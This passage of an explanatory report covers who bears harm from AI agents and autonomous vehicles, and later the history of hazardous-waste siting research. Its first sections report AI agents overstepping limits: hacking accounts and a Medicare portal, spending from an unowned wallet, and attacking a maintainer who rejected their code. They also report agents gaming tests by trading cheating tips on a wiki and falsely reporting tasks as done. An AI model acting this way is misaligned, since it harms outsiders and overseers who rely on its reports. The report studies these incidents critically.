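The same agents also got into four accounts on four other services. OpenAI says they used two of the accounts and only read the other two. It didn't name the services, but one was Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, whose technology chief confirmed that an agent had hacked a customer's asset, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Modal's own platform was intact. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) traced the hacked system to CyberGym, the project behind the benchmark.

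OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the services, but the people harmed in such cases are the account holders, who may hear about it only if the service tells them.

Other developers had similar accidents during tests. Anthropic disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository, which put anyone who might install it at risk. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered an outside company's system. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had got into three companies' systems. According to the Inquirer, the same contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly left the internet connected in Meta's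 test and in three of Anthropic's.

The affected companies had no part in any of these tests. First accounts tended to understate what had happened. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes how both developers published longer reports weeks later, showing that the agents had done more than first reported.

### Public bodies

On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Documents tabled in parliament show that word of the breach spread slowly. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

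The agency noticed the email a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia went 84 days without knowing, and OpenAI knew for at least the last 30.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or personal information, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave a similar assurance "at this stage" (*OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, SBS News, 2026). Patients seem to have lost nothing. Taxpayers paid for the investigation, a rapid review and a taskforce, and the government had to check three other systems that the agent might have compromised, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth,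 2026).

OpenAI's delay was bad, but Services Australia has also been slow to report data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of 165 breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven financial years. The agency took 50 days or more to report 117 of them.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In a separate case, an agent looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them. OpenAI classed both cases as critical. It hasn't said which government ran the website, so no one there can ask about it in parliament, as an Australian senator did when she requested the Medicare emails.

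### Volunteers

DseWiki is a mostly dormant German programming wiki that anyone can edit and volunteers moderate. For about two months from mid-May, OpenAI's agents used it as a message board to trade tips on cheating in tests, and made more than 15,000 edits. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the moderators began deleting the pages in June and that the agents tried to carry on.

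The moderators mostly lost time. Undoing 15,000 edits at a minute each would take 250 hours, though deleting whole pages is faster. Some of the account names referred to OpenAI, so the moderators may have guessed where the agents came from, but the company confirmed it only in September, after Reuters had reported the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks.

OpenAI explained that it had considered the wiki a case of misalignment, in which a model does something its developer didn't intend, similar to cases it had already described. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints the explanation in full. Until then, OpenAI had treated misalignment mainly as a research question. That view focuses on the agents' behaviour and largely leaves out the people cleaning up after them. A breach at a company gets a different response. Insurance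 Journal (2026) noted that within about three weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion, the European Commission had held talks with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers found at least 12 more small sites that agents had reached. One was a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, where agents that seem to have been OpenAI's made close to 30 edits between May and July.

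Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change that an agent had submitted, and the agent published an article attacking him by name. It accused him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes the article as an attempt to damage his reputation.

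Shambaugh found the article himself. The person running the agent never gave a name, so Shambaugh had nobody to hold responsible, but he had a blog and an audience of programmers who understood what had happened. Someone without either could only have hoped that employers didn't find the article.

### People whose data someone else held

Some victims are individuals who left something valuable in a place they didn't control. On 26 June an OpenAI model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. The question of permission came up more than once in its written reasoning, but the model then treated the money as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September. The money belonged to someone else, though the sum may well have been small, since OpenAI described the wallet as a test wallet.

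The researchers who traced the smaller sites also found agents using other people's access keys to fetch crime statistics from an FBI website. The statistics were public, so the key holders probably lost little, although a site could block a key that an agent had overused. Agents also requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, and in the process wrote one user's key into a public log that the user would have little reason to check.

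The cases divide by who noticed the problem and how long the responsible party took to come forward.

| Affected | Who noticed first | When the responsible party came forward |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own staff and tools | 21 July, 12 days after the intrusion began |
| Services Australia | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | 10 September, 83 days after the breach |
| DseWiki's moderators | The moderators, by June | Early September, more than three months after the edits began |
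| Owner of the cryptocurrency wallet | OpenAI, in September, as far as anyone knows | Mid-October, in public, more than three months after the payment |
| Scott Shambaugh | Shambaugh | The operator never gave a name |

Hugging Face noticed because it had paid for monitoring, and the moderators and Shambaugh noticed because the agents' work was on public pages. When an agent quietly copied files or spent from a neglected account, others found out only because the developer went back through its own logs and decided to tell someone.

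### What agents do to people who don't own them

Most of these victims never dealt with the agent directly, but many people will deal with agents directly, for instance by emailing someone whose assistant reads the mail. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents to see what happens to people who do. They used OpenClaw, the same program as in the fitness-class case, and gave each agent its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Four agents ran on Moonshot's model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus.

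Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions. Anyone else who interacted with it was a non-owner. Over two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents, some normally and some trying to break them.

The study describes eleven failures. Agents obeyed non-owners who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, and passed defamatory claims to other agents. One agent, trying to keep something confidential, disabled its email program without confirming that the sensitive information was gone. This harmed its owner and may not have protected the person whose secret it was.

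In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. Such reports can seriously harm outsiders. For example, if you ask a company's agent to delete your medical details and it falsely replies that it has, the company still has your details and you have no reason to check.

Shapira and colleagues also report attempts to exploit the agents that failed, including one in which agents refused to help fake the sender of an email. The study can't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for failures and needed only one successful attempt to prove that a weakness existed. Humans also started most of the agents' actions. The non-owners were researchers who had agreed to take part, so no outsider was harmed, but a shop's customers or a doctor's patients would be in the same position without having agreed to it.

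### People who attack with agents

As far as the public evidence shows, nobody told the agents in the cases described so far to hurt anyone. Deliberate attacks using agents have probably had many more victims.

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not otherwise new. It thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. That is less reassuring for a dental practice or a sports club, where nobody's job includes security, than for a bank. Cheaper attacks also make small targets like these more worthwhile.

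Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). At the spring rate, it would have received at most about 107 in 16 days, so at least 720 need some other explanation.

AI is one possible explanation, and many of the breaches are thought to involve it, but the number is unknown. Victims usually learn that somebody got in, but often can't tell whether that person typed the commands or had an agent do it. A single break-in at a shared supplier can also lead many of its clients to file reports. Based on the published figures, AI could have been involved in anywhere from a small part of the 720 to nearly all of them.

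The number of victims may differ greatly from the 830 reports, because each report comes from an organisation and the people harmed are the customers or patients in its records, perhaps a dozen or perhaps a million. They depend on the organisation to tell them, and it may have found out late itself.

### Harm that nobody reports

All of this evidence is lopsided. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, and it had usually learned of them months later. It began publishing such reports in September under a voluntary framework described in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). A long list from one developer doesn't prove that its agents are the worst, because OpenAI searched billions of runs to find its cases, and a company that didn't search would have none to report.

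Still, outsiders found sites that OpenAI hadn't disclosed. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, to examine the Hugging Face breach, but limited their review to roughly the week of the attack and their time in its offices to a few days. Nolan quotes critics who thought that terms like these ruled out a truly independent investigation.

Many of the published cases also come from developers' own testing, where the company keeps the logs. When a customer's agent harms a stranger, as happened at the gym, the evidence may be on the customer's laptop. Some researchers have tried to get around this by collecting what users post. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes one such effort, which found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour in more than 180,000 transcripts shared on X. But users mostly post about what an agent did to them,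 and a stranger who lost a booking has no transcript to share.

Incident databases don't give a reliable count of harms, because they rely on news reports. The OECD's monitor has two entries that cover the Hugging Face breach. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies it as an incident with realised harm. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* covers that breach along with others and classifies them as a hazard, on the grounds that no direct harm has occurred. An AI system wrote both labels. A count of harms based on these entries would depend on which article the system had read.

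Better data would start with a duty to report incidents. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki case, according to Nolan. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. Those reports go to the EU's AI Office, but the wiki's moderators would also need to be told. A deadline for telling the people affected, through a contact address that someone checks every day, would have saved Services Australia most of its 84-day delay.

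*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that investigators need enough information to test possible causes, including how the developer trained the system, what inputs it received, and what errors it made while acting. It recommends that developers and deployers keep this information for them. To show who bears the harm, an incident report would also need to record the type of victim, the loss, the date the victim found out, and whether anyone paid. Privacy regulators could add a question to their existing breach forms about signs that an agent was involved, with "don't know" as an allowed answer. Developers would have to publish how many tasks their agents perform, since 19 cases could be a high rate or a very low one.

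Even then, some harm would go unreported, but two independent lists would give a rough idea of how much. Suppose a developer's logs show 40 affected websites, and outside researchers independently find 20, of which 10 are also in the logs. This overlap suggests that the developer caught about half of the affected sites, so the total would be around 80. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make a site more or less likely to be on the other. In practice, both lists would tend to miss the same obscure sites, so the true number would probably be higher than 80.

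## Who is exposed to robotaxis, delivery robots and drones

A stranger harmed by a software agent may never learn which one did it. Robotaxis, delivery robots and drones are easier to trace because they have a physical location, so researchers can compare where they travel with where their customers live. This comparison can show whether the people exposed to the risks live in neighbourhoods that use the service or bear those risks for customers elsewhere.

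### Comparing risk with trips

One simple measure is a neighbourhood's share of all robotaxi miles divided by its residents' share of all robotaxi trips. A ratio of 1 means the neighbourhood has as much robotaxi traffic as you would expect from its residents' use. The numbers below are invented.

| Neighbourhood | Share of robotaxi miles | Residents' share of trips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 35% | 25% | 1.4 |
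| Affluent residential district | 25% | 60% | 0.4 |
| Poorer district beside the depot | 40% | 15% | 2.7 |

The same calculation works for crashes, blocked crosswalks or noise complaints. Sorting the neighbourhoods by income, race, age or disability would then show which groups live where the ratios are high.

Robotaxi trips have to be counted by where riders live, because a pickup outside a restaurant doesn't show whether the passenger lives nearby. Some riders live outside the area altogether. Waymo worked with the consultancy AECOM on a report about tourists who use its cars in the Bay Area.

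Measures of exposure to robotaxis have to include the miles they drive empty. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (2026) analyses 86 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in California between August 2023 and December 2025. About 54% of those miles were driven with a passenger, which leaves some 40 million without one. The share with a passenger has hardly risen since mid-2025. Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California's driverless taxis* (2026) leaves out empty cars, which suits a measure of benefit but would understate exposure.

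Streets in a neighbourhood with a high ratio still become safer if Waymo's cars replace enough human driving on them. The cars probably do so on a busy main road, but may not on a side street that leads to a depot, because an empty car on its way to charge replaces little traffic there. Injuries can therefore fall across a city but rise on the streets around the depot. Ordinary ride-hailing has a similar problem, with more than 40% of its miles driven without a paying passenger, according to an estimate cited by Abdelhalim.

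The closest model for such a study is *Local Inequities in the Relative Production of and Exposure to Vehicular Air Pollution in Los Angeles* (2023), which compared how much the residents of each census tract (typically about 4,000 people) drive with how much traffic pollution they breathe. Other things equal, residents of tracts with more driving were exposed to less pollution, and race predicted exposure even after the researchers controlled for other factors. White commuters typically drove through tracts that were much less white than their own, while other commuters did not pass through tracts much whiter than theirs.

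### What researchers have measured

Studies of robotaxis, delivery robots and drones have measured crashes or access to the service, but no published study has measured both for the same people.

The most detailed crash study covers San Francisco. In *Investigating Robotaxi Crash Severity with Geographical Random Forest and the Urban Environment*, Jiao, Baik and colleagues (2025) took 496 crashes from 2019 to 2024 and recorded the shops, land use, intersections and transit stops within 400 metres of each. They trained a model to predict whether a given crash would be serious. It predicted worse outcomes in residential areas such as the Outer Sunset than on mixed commercial streets downtown. The researchers suggest this may be because cars go faster on quiet streets, and because children, joggers and people crossing mid-block are harder to anticipate.

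This evidence is fairly weak. The model classified 78% of crashes correctly, but about 83% caused minor damage or none, so labeling every crash minor would have been more accurate. Only 39% of the crashes it classified as serious were serious. In a simpler comparison, the amount of residential land nearby did not differ significantly between serious and minor crashes. In 44% of the crashes, the car was not driving itself. The study has no data on income or race and does not measure how often crashes happen.

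Crashes seem to be most frequent downtown. Wang, Jiang and Jun, in *How Built Environments Shape Robotaxi Crashes in San Francisco*, found that population, building density and the number of businesses were among the best predictors of where crashes cluster. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which draws on Waymo's filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), counts 266 collisions in the last quarter of 2025, spread over 191 of the 1,796 census tracts where Waymo operated. The five worst tracts were all in San Francisco, but only one of them had also been among the worst in the previous quarter, so finding a pattern by income would take several years of data.

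Parts of downtown are poor, too. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents logged by San Francisco's fire department (15%) happened around the Tenderloin, a small and very poor district in the city centre. However, the Tenderloin is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency crews. Firefighters record the incidents they run into, so a robotaxi that blocked a street in a quiet suburb might not appear in their list.

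Studies of the benefits mostly rely on models. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) examined methods for coordinating fleets in three cities and found that neighbouring zones repeatedly got slower service than the length of their trips would explain. The gap grew as demand rose. *Equity Impacts of Public Transit Network Redesign with Shared Autonomous Mobility Services* (2025) modelled Chicago and found that adding a fairness goal improved access to jobs mainly in zones south and west of the centre. Who gains therefore depends partly on what the operator sets its software to optimise.

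### Where the injured live

These crash maps all show where people were hit, which can be a long way from where they live. Rutgers University–Camden's *Who Bears the Risk?* shows how much this difference matters in ordinary Boston traffic. It uses ambulance records from 2016 to 2021, covering nearly 3,500 crashes in which a city resident was hit while walking or cycling.

Neighbourhoods where at most 10% of residents were white had 5.7 crashes per 1,000 residents and workers, compared with 1.6 in neighbourhoods where at least 77% were white. About half of the crashes involving residents of neighbourhoods of colour happened outside their home areas, compared with 35% for residents of white neighbourhoods. Many of the people injured in the whiter, richer areas had come from elsewhere, often from communities of colour.

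A robotaxi company that serves only a rich district could therefore put people from poorer districts at risk, because they work there, wait for buses there or cycle through. A map of crash sites would attribute that risk to the rich district. The Boston rates don't adjust for how much people walk, so they can't show whether the streets are more dangerous or people without cars spend more time on them, though either would matter for exposure to robotaxis.

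Boston's racial pattern may not hold elsewhere. *Examining Traffic Safety across Communities* (Ryan, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2025) found that poorer areas consistently had higher crash risk, but the link between race and risk varied by state. In Oregon, for example, areas with more Black residents had lower risk. Arizona, one of the places where companies have tested self-driving cars longest, had higher pedestrian and cyclist death rates than the country as a whole in nearly every demographic group.

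### Tempe and San Francisco

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel and no passenger. Federal investigators found that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The employee had been looking at a phone.

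Uber had moved test cars to Arizona after California revoked their registrations in December 2016 because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Arizona's governor publicly welcomed the cars but suspended Uber's testing after the crash. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, which sold its self-driving business the following year. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Herzberg was homeless and very unlikely to have become a customer.

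In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman near Market Street in downtown San Francisco, in the middle of a robotaxi service area, after a human driver had knocked her into its path. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials said the company had not shown them the dragging. In 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. News reports put the woman's settlement at $8 million to $12 million. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

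The people around the woman probably used robotaxis, but that doesn't mean she did. She did receive a large payment from a company with a very rich owner.

### Children and school buses

In autumn 2025, the Austin, Texas, school district reported that Waymo's cars kept driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo issued a software recall in December, and federal crash investigators opened an inquiry in January 2026. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported in April that the cars had kept passing buses illegally after a software update, and that Waymo had refused to stop operating around schools. Also in January, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked to under 6 miles per hour by the time it hit the child.

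Children are an especially clear example of people who are exposed to robotaxis but benefit less from them. In California, Waymo's account holders must be at least 18. In CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), which approved a much larger service area in August, staff describe asking Waymo for more detail on how it keeps children from riding alone. The rule is reasonable for children's safety, but it means that a ten-year-old walking to school shares the road with robotaxis and can ride in one only with an adult.

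### Sidewalks, curb ramps and bike lanes

In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when she found a delivery robot on the curb ramp she needed. She wrote that it left her stuck in the street as the lights changed. The university paused its robot trial. In September 2025 a man on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, California, posted a video of a Serve Robotics delivery robot getting in his way and colliding with him. By the end of that year Serve had about 2,000 robots in several American cities.

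Delivery robots can block wheelchair users partly because both need the same ramps and the same clear strip of sidewalk, while someone on foot can step around a robot. Some disabled people also benefit from food delivery, so a fair count would record both how often they order and how often robots block them.

Robotaxis may help some disabled people and not others, a difference that a single figure for "people with disabilities" would average out. In Kagan-Kans (2026), *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people*, a guide-dog user says that about half of Uber and Lyft drivers refuse to take her, and another blind woman describes her first driverless ride, in Phoenix, as freedom. Wheelchair users worry that the cars will leave them behind.

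Cyclists have similar disagreements. Christopher White of the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition told Streetsblog NYC that Waymos pull into bike lanes "all the time" for pickups and drop-offs, and that the company had called avoiding this "too high a bar" because customers expect it. Yet the California Bicycle Coalition and the Silicon Valley Bicycle Coalition wrote to the CPUC in support of Waymo's expansion in 2026. They may think cars that stop in bike lanes are acceptable if they rarely hit anyone.

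### Homes under the flight path

Drone noise affects people who may never order a delivery. Residents of Bonython, a suburb of Canberra, Australia, complained about a trial that Wing, a sister company of Waymo, began in 2018. Wing moved its base to an industrial area, developed a quieter drone and stopped flying in Canberra in 2023. It now delivers for Walmart in several American cities. In College Station, Texas, the mayor wrote to the federal aviation regulator in 2024 to oppose Amazon's plan to more than double its daily flights. Amazon left the city in 2025 but still flies elsewhere.

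People who live near a drone base are exposed to the most noise from its flights. Suppose a base makes 200 deliveries a day to homes spread evenly within 4 kilometres, and each drone flies straight out and back. About 32 flights a day would pass within 50 metres of a house 200 metres from the base, compared with about two for a house 2 kilometres away. If both households order equally often, the nearer one gets noise from over ten times as many close flights for the same service. Varying the routes wouldn't help much, because every flight has to start and end at the base.

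### Near the customers, or where it is easy

On one view, the people at risk from robotaxis live near the people who benefit, because robotaxi companies want paying passengers and so start in dense or affluent districts. Early testing in California fits this view. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), 95% of the self-driving crashes reported there between 2015 and 2019 were in San Francisco, Mountain View and Palo Alto, where companies did most of their testing. The last two are wealthy towns in Silicon Valley.

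One view is that companies test where the rules are loose and park their cars where land is cheap. Uber's move to Arizona is the clearest example. Kagan-Kans notes that Texas, Florida, Arizona and Georgia welcomed self-driving cars, while most Democratic-led states and cities were slow to admit them. Three of the five metropolitan areas in Waymo's latest safety analysis are in Texas, Arizona and Georgia.

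Both views can be right, because permissive rules seem to influence which state a company enters, and demand seems to influence which neighbourhoods it serves there. Phoenix was exposed to the risk early, but it also got the service. People face the risk without the service mainly when cars drive without offering rides, as during testing or on the way to a depot.

Some robotaxi depots are in wealthy areas. Driving without passengers costs money, so companies have a reason to pay for land near their riders. In 2024, residents of apartments beside a Waymo parking lot in central San Francisco complained that the cars honked at one another at night, and Waymo changed the software to stop it. In 2025, the affluent city of Santa Monica ordered Waymo to stop overnight charging at two sites after neighbours complained about beeping and lights, and the dispute went to court. A few complaints are a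 poor guide to who is most exposed, though, since wealthier residents may be more likely to complain and to get a response.

Andrew Dannenberg, a public health researcher at the University of Washington, points out in Streetsblog SF's *Is America Ready for the Equity Impacts of the AV Revolution?* that testing only in richer areas is also unfair. It spares low-income communities the risks of testing, but they may then never get the service, even if they want it.

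### The records that would settle it

California already collects some of the necessary data. Streetsblog California (2020) reported that the CPUC's original rules required the time, date, census tract and occupancy of each trip, along with total empty miles. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) added the exact location of each incident. It also requires companies to report cars that stall for two minutes or more and need outside help, and whether those cars blocked a crosswalk, curb ramp, bike lane or bus stop. A robotaxi that deliberately stops in a bike lane to drop someone off doesn't count as stalled. The rules don't cover sidewalk robots or drones.

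Much of this data is hidden from the public. Companies can claim that it is confidential, and in 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission put off deciding whether those claims were valid. In a January 2026 filing, Waymo released some figures on stalled cars but said it was keeping its confidentiality claims for the quarterly reports.

Three additions would be enough for a first proper study:

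- miles by census tract, with passenger trips, drives to a pickup, other empty driving and testing listed separately;
- trips by the rider's home area, which companies could estimate from billing postcodes and publish only for areas with enough riders to protect privacy;
- the home area and age of each injured person, and whether they used a wheelchair or other mobility aid.

If companies mostly operate where their customers are, passenger miles, empty driving and riders' homes should cluster in the same places. If they mostly operate where land is cheap, empty driving and testing should be heaviest in poorer tracts where few riders live. Injury records would then show whether the people hit in rich districts live there. The Boston study suggests that this can't be assumed.

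## Which communities have absorbed the risks of hazardous facilities

Robotaxi depots are too new for anyone to say whether they will cluster in poorer districts. But American researchers have spent four decades studying who lives beside landfills, incinerators and other hazardous waste facilities, and why.

The research grew out of protests in Warren County, North Carolina, where most residents were Black. In 1978 illegal dumpers left PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, along 241 miles of road in North Carolina. The state decided to bury the contaminated soil in Warren County, and in 1982 police made more than 500 arrests at demonstrations against the landfill. Two members of Congress then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government, to find out who lived near such landfills in the Southeast.

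GAO's *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills* (1983) examined eight states and identified four landfills that were not located at a factory. Black residents made up 90%, 66%, 52% and 38% of the small census areas around them, in states whose populations were 22% to 30% Black. At least 26% of the people in each area were poor. GAO did not examine why those sites were chosen or who lived there at the time, and four landfills are too few to establish a national pattern.

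The United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination whose civil rights staff had joined the Warren County protests, then commissioned a national study, *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987), which compared zip codes. On average, people of colour made up 12% of the population in zip codes without a commercial hazardous waste facility, 24% in those with one, and 38% in those with at least two or with one of the country's five largest landfills. Race predicted the location of facilities better than income or home values, even after the researchers allowed for region and urbanisation.

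The church also found that three in five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in a community with an abandoned toxic waste site. This is weaker evidence of unequal risk than it sounds, because more than half of all Americans lived in such a community.

Other researchers soon disagreed. Douglas Anderton and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts used census tracts, which are usually smaller than zip codes, and reported in 1994 that tracts with a hazardous waste facility had a slightly lower Black share than other tracts in the same metropolitan areas. GAO's *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste* (1995) examined ordinary municipal landfills and found that fewer than half had a higher share of minority or low-income residents within a mile than in the rest of the county. Household rubbish and hazardous waste go to different places, so this finding doesn't contradict the church's, but it shows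 that the pattern need not hold for every unwanted facility.

### Who counts as a neighbour

Much of the disagreement came from how studies decided who lived near a facility. Most national studies had compared residents of the tracts or zip codes that contained a facility with everyone else. Mohai and Saha (2007), in *Racial Inequality in the Distribution of Hazardous Waste*, showed that this method can badly misjudge who lives nearby. About half of the country's commercial hazardous waste facilities stood within a quarter of a mile of their tract's boundary, and the tracts ranged from under 0.1 to more than 7,500 square miles.

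Suppose a plant stands just inside the edge of a large rural tract with 4,000 residents, 10% of them people of colour. Across the road is a small, crowded tract, also with 4,000 residents, 70% of them people of colour. The old method counts everyone in the rural tract as exposed, including people who live 20 miles away, and everyone in the crowded tract as unexposed. If 200 people from the rural tract and 3,000 from the crowded one live within a mile of the plant, about 66% of the people living that close are people of colour, but the old method gives 10%.

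Mohai and Saha instead located 608 facilities precisely and counted the tracts that lay mostly within a mile of a facility. They used the same facilities as an earlier study by the legal scholar Vicki Been, and the 1990 census, so only the method differed.

| Share of residents | Tracts containing a facility | All other tracts | Tracts mostly within a mile of a facility | Tracts farther away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
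| People of colour | 25.4% | 24.2% | 46.2% | 24.0% |
| Below the poverty line | 13.6% | 13.1% | 20.6% | 13.0% |

The racial gap grew from 1.2 percentage points to 22.2. A second version of the method draws an exact circle and assigns it a share of each tract's population in proportion to area. With this version, people of colour made up 43.2% of residents within a mile, so the result doesn't depend on one way of handling the edges. University of Michigan's *Minority, low-income neighborhoods targeted for hazardous waste* cites a later count, in which people of colour were more than half of residents within 3 kilometres.

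The distance-based method also changed what seemed to explain the gap. Once researchers accounted for income, jobs and education, a tract's Black and Hispanic shares did not predict whether it had a facility under the old method, but both remained strong predictors under the new one. Distance is still only a rough stand-in for risk, since it doesn't account for wind, groundwater or how well a company runs its plant.

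### Did the facilities or the residents come first?

A map of who lives near a facility today can't show whether companies chose poor and minority areas or whether poor and minority residents moved in later, when homes nearby became cheaper. Been (1994), in *Locally Undesirable Land Uses in Minority Neighborhoods*, raised this question because the remedy depends on the answer. Better siting rules will help if companies and officials pick vulnerable places, but if lower housing prices draw poor and minority residents to the facilities, even fairly chosen sites would end up with an unfair share of them as neighbours within a couple of decades.

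Vicki Been looked up who lived near the four landfills in GAO's study around the time each one opened. The Black share of the local population was 1.6 to 3.3 times that of the state, so the siting itself was unequal. Afterwards the Black share fell in all four places, most sharply in one part of Chester County, South Carolina, from 50% in 1970 to 32% in 1990. People did not seem to be moving near the landfills for cheaper housing.

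The result in Houston was nearly the opposite. The sociologist Robert Bullard had reported that 21 of the city's 25 landfills and incinerators were in mostly Black neighbourhoods, though only 28% of residents were Black. After Been removed duplicates and old city dumps without usable census data, ten sites remained. Five of them had opened in areas with a higher Black share than the city as a whole. By 1990 all seven landfill areas had a higher Black share, and home values around most of them had dropped relative to the rest of the county. Been guessed, from only 14 sites in total, that the results differed because people move house less often in the countryside and because the big rural landfills created jobs that drew white workers in.

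Two national studies followed, by John Michael Oakes and colleagues in 1996 and by Been and Francis Gupta in 1997. Neither found much support for either explanation, and Been and Gupta found that poorer tracts were less likely to get a facility. But Mohai and Saha point out in their 2015 review, *Which came first, people or pollution?*, that both studies compared whole tracts and so had the boundary problem.

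Manuel Pastor and colleagues (2001) measured distance to hazardous waste facilities that arrived in Los Angeles County between 1970 and 1990. The facilities went to neighbourhoods that already had more minority residents, lower incomes and fewer homeowners. After the facilities opened, minority residents did not move in any faster than elsewhere. Areas where one ethnic group was replacing another, which Pastor's team called "ethnic churning", were also more likely to get a facility, even if the total minority share stayed the same. One plausible reason is that new neighbours haven't yet formed the groups that fight planning applications. According to UC Santa Cruz's *New Study Documents How Hazards Are Sited*, a rule against any new facility that widened the existing gap would have stopped or changed nearly half of those sitings.

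Mohai and Saha (2015) published the first national study to combine precise distances with a record over time. For 319 facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995, they compared the people living within 3 kilometres with everyone else, using the census nearest to each opening. In all six five-year periods, the neighbours were disproportionately people of colour when the facilities opened. The gap then widened, mainly because white residents left while Hispanic and Asian residents moved in. Where earlier census data existed, these movements had usually begun before the facility opened. Mohai and Saha concluded that neighbourhoods in transition attract facilities more than facilities attract minority residents.

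They also tested whether race still predicted siting after accounting for property values, education and occupation. They conclude that it did throughout the 30 years, but their results are less consistent.

| Facilities opened | Number | Groups whose local share predicted a facility, after controls | Did low property values predict one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1970 | 26 | Hispanic | No |
| 1971–1975 | 55 | None | No |
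| 1976–1980 | 88 | Black, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander | No |
| 1981–1985 | 68 | Black, Hispanic | Yes |
| 1986–1990 | 58 | Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander | Yes |
| 1991–1995 | 24 | Asian and Pacific Islander | Yes |

In the two earliest periods, a larger Black share of the population predicted fewer facilities after controls. So there is strong evidence that facilities arrived in places that were already disproportionately non-white, but strong evidence that race mattered separately from class exists only for about 1976 to 1990.

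The sample goes back only to the 1970 census, so it can't show whether neighbourhoods were already changing before the 81 facilities of the first decade arrived. It also includes only facilities still operating in 1999. Been describes a study by the economist James Hamilton, who found that companies were less likely to plan cuts in capacity as a county's minority share rose. If they followed the same pattern when closing plants, a larger share of the facilities in white areas would have closed before 1999, and the sample would make the original siting look more unequal than it was.

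### Why facilities went where they did

Cheap land is the simplest explanation for why hazardous facilities are built in poor areas, though it explains little before 1981, when property values began to predict siting in Mohai and Saha's data. A waste company needs a large plot near roads, and such plots cost less where poor people live.

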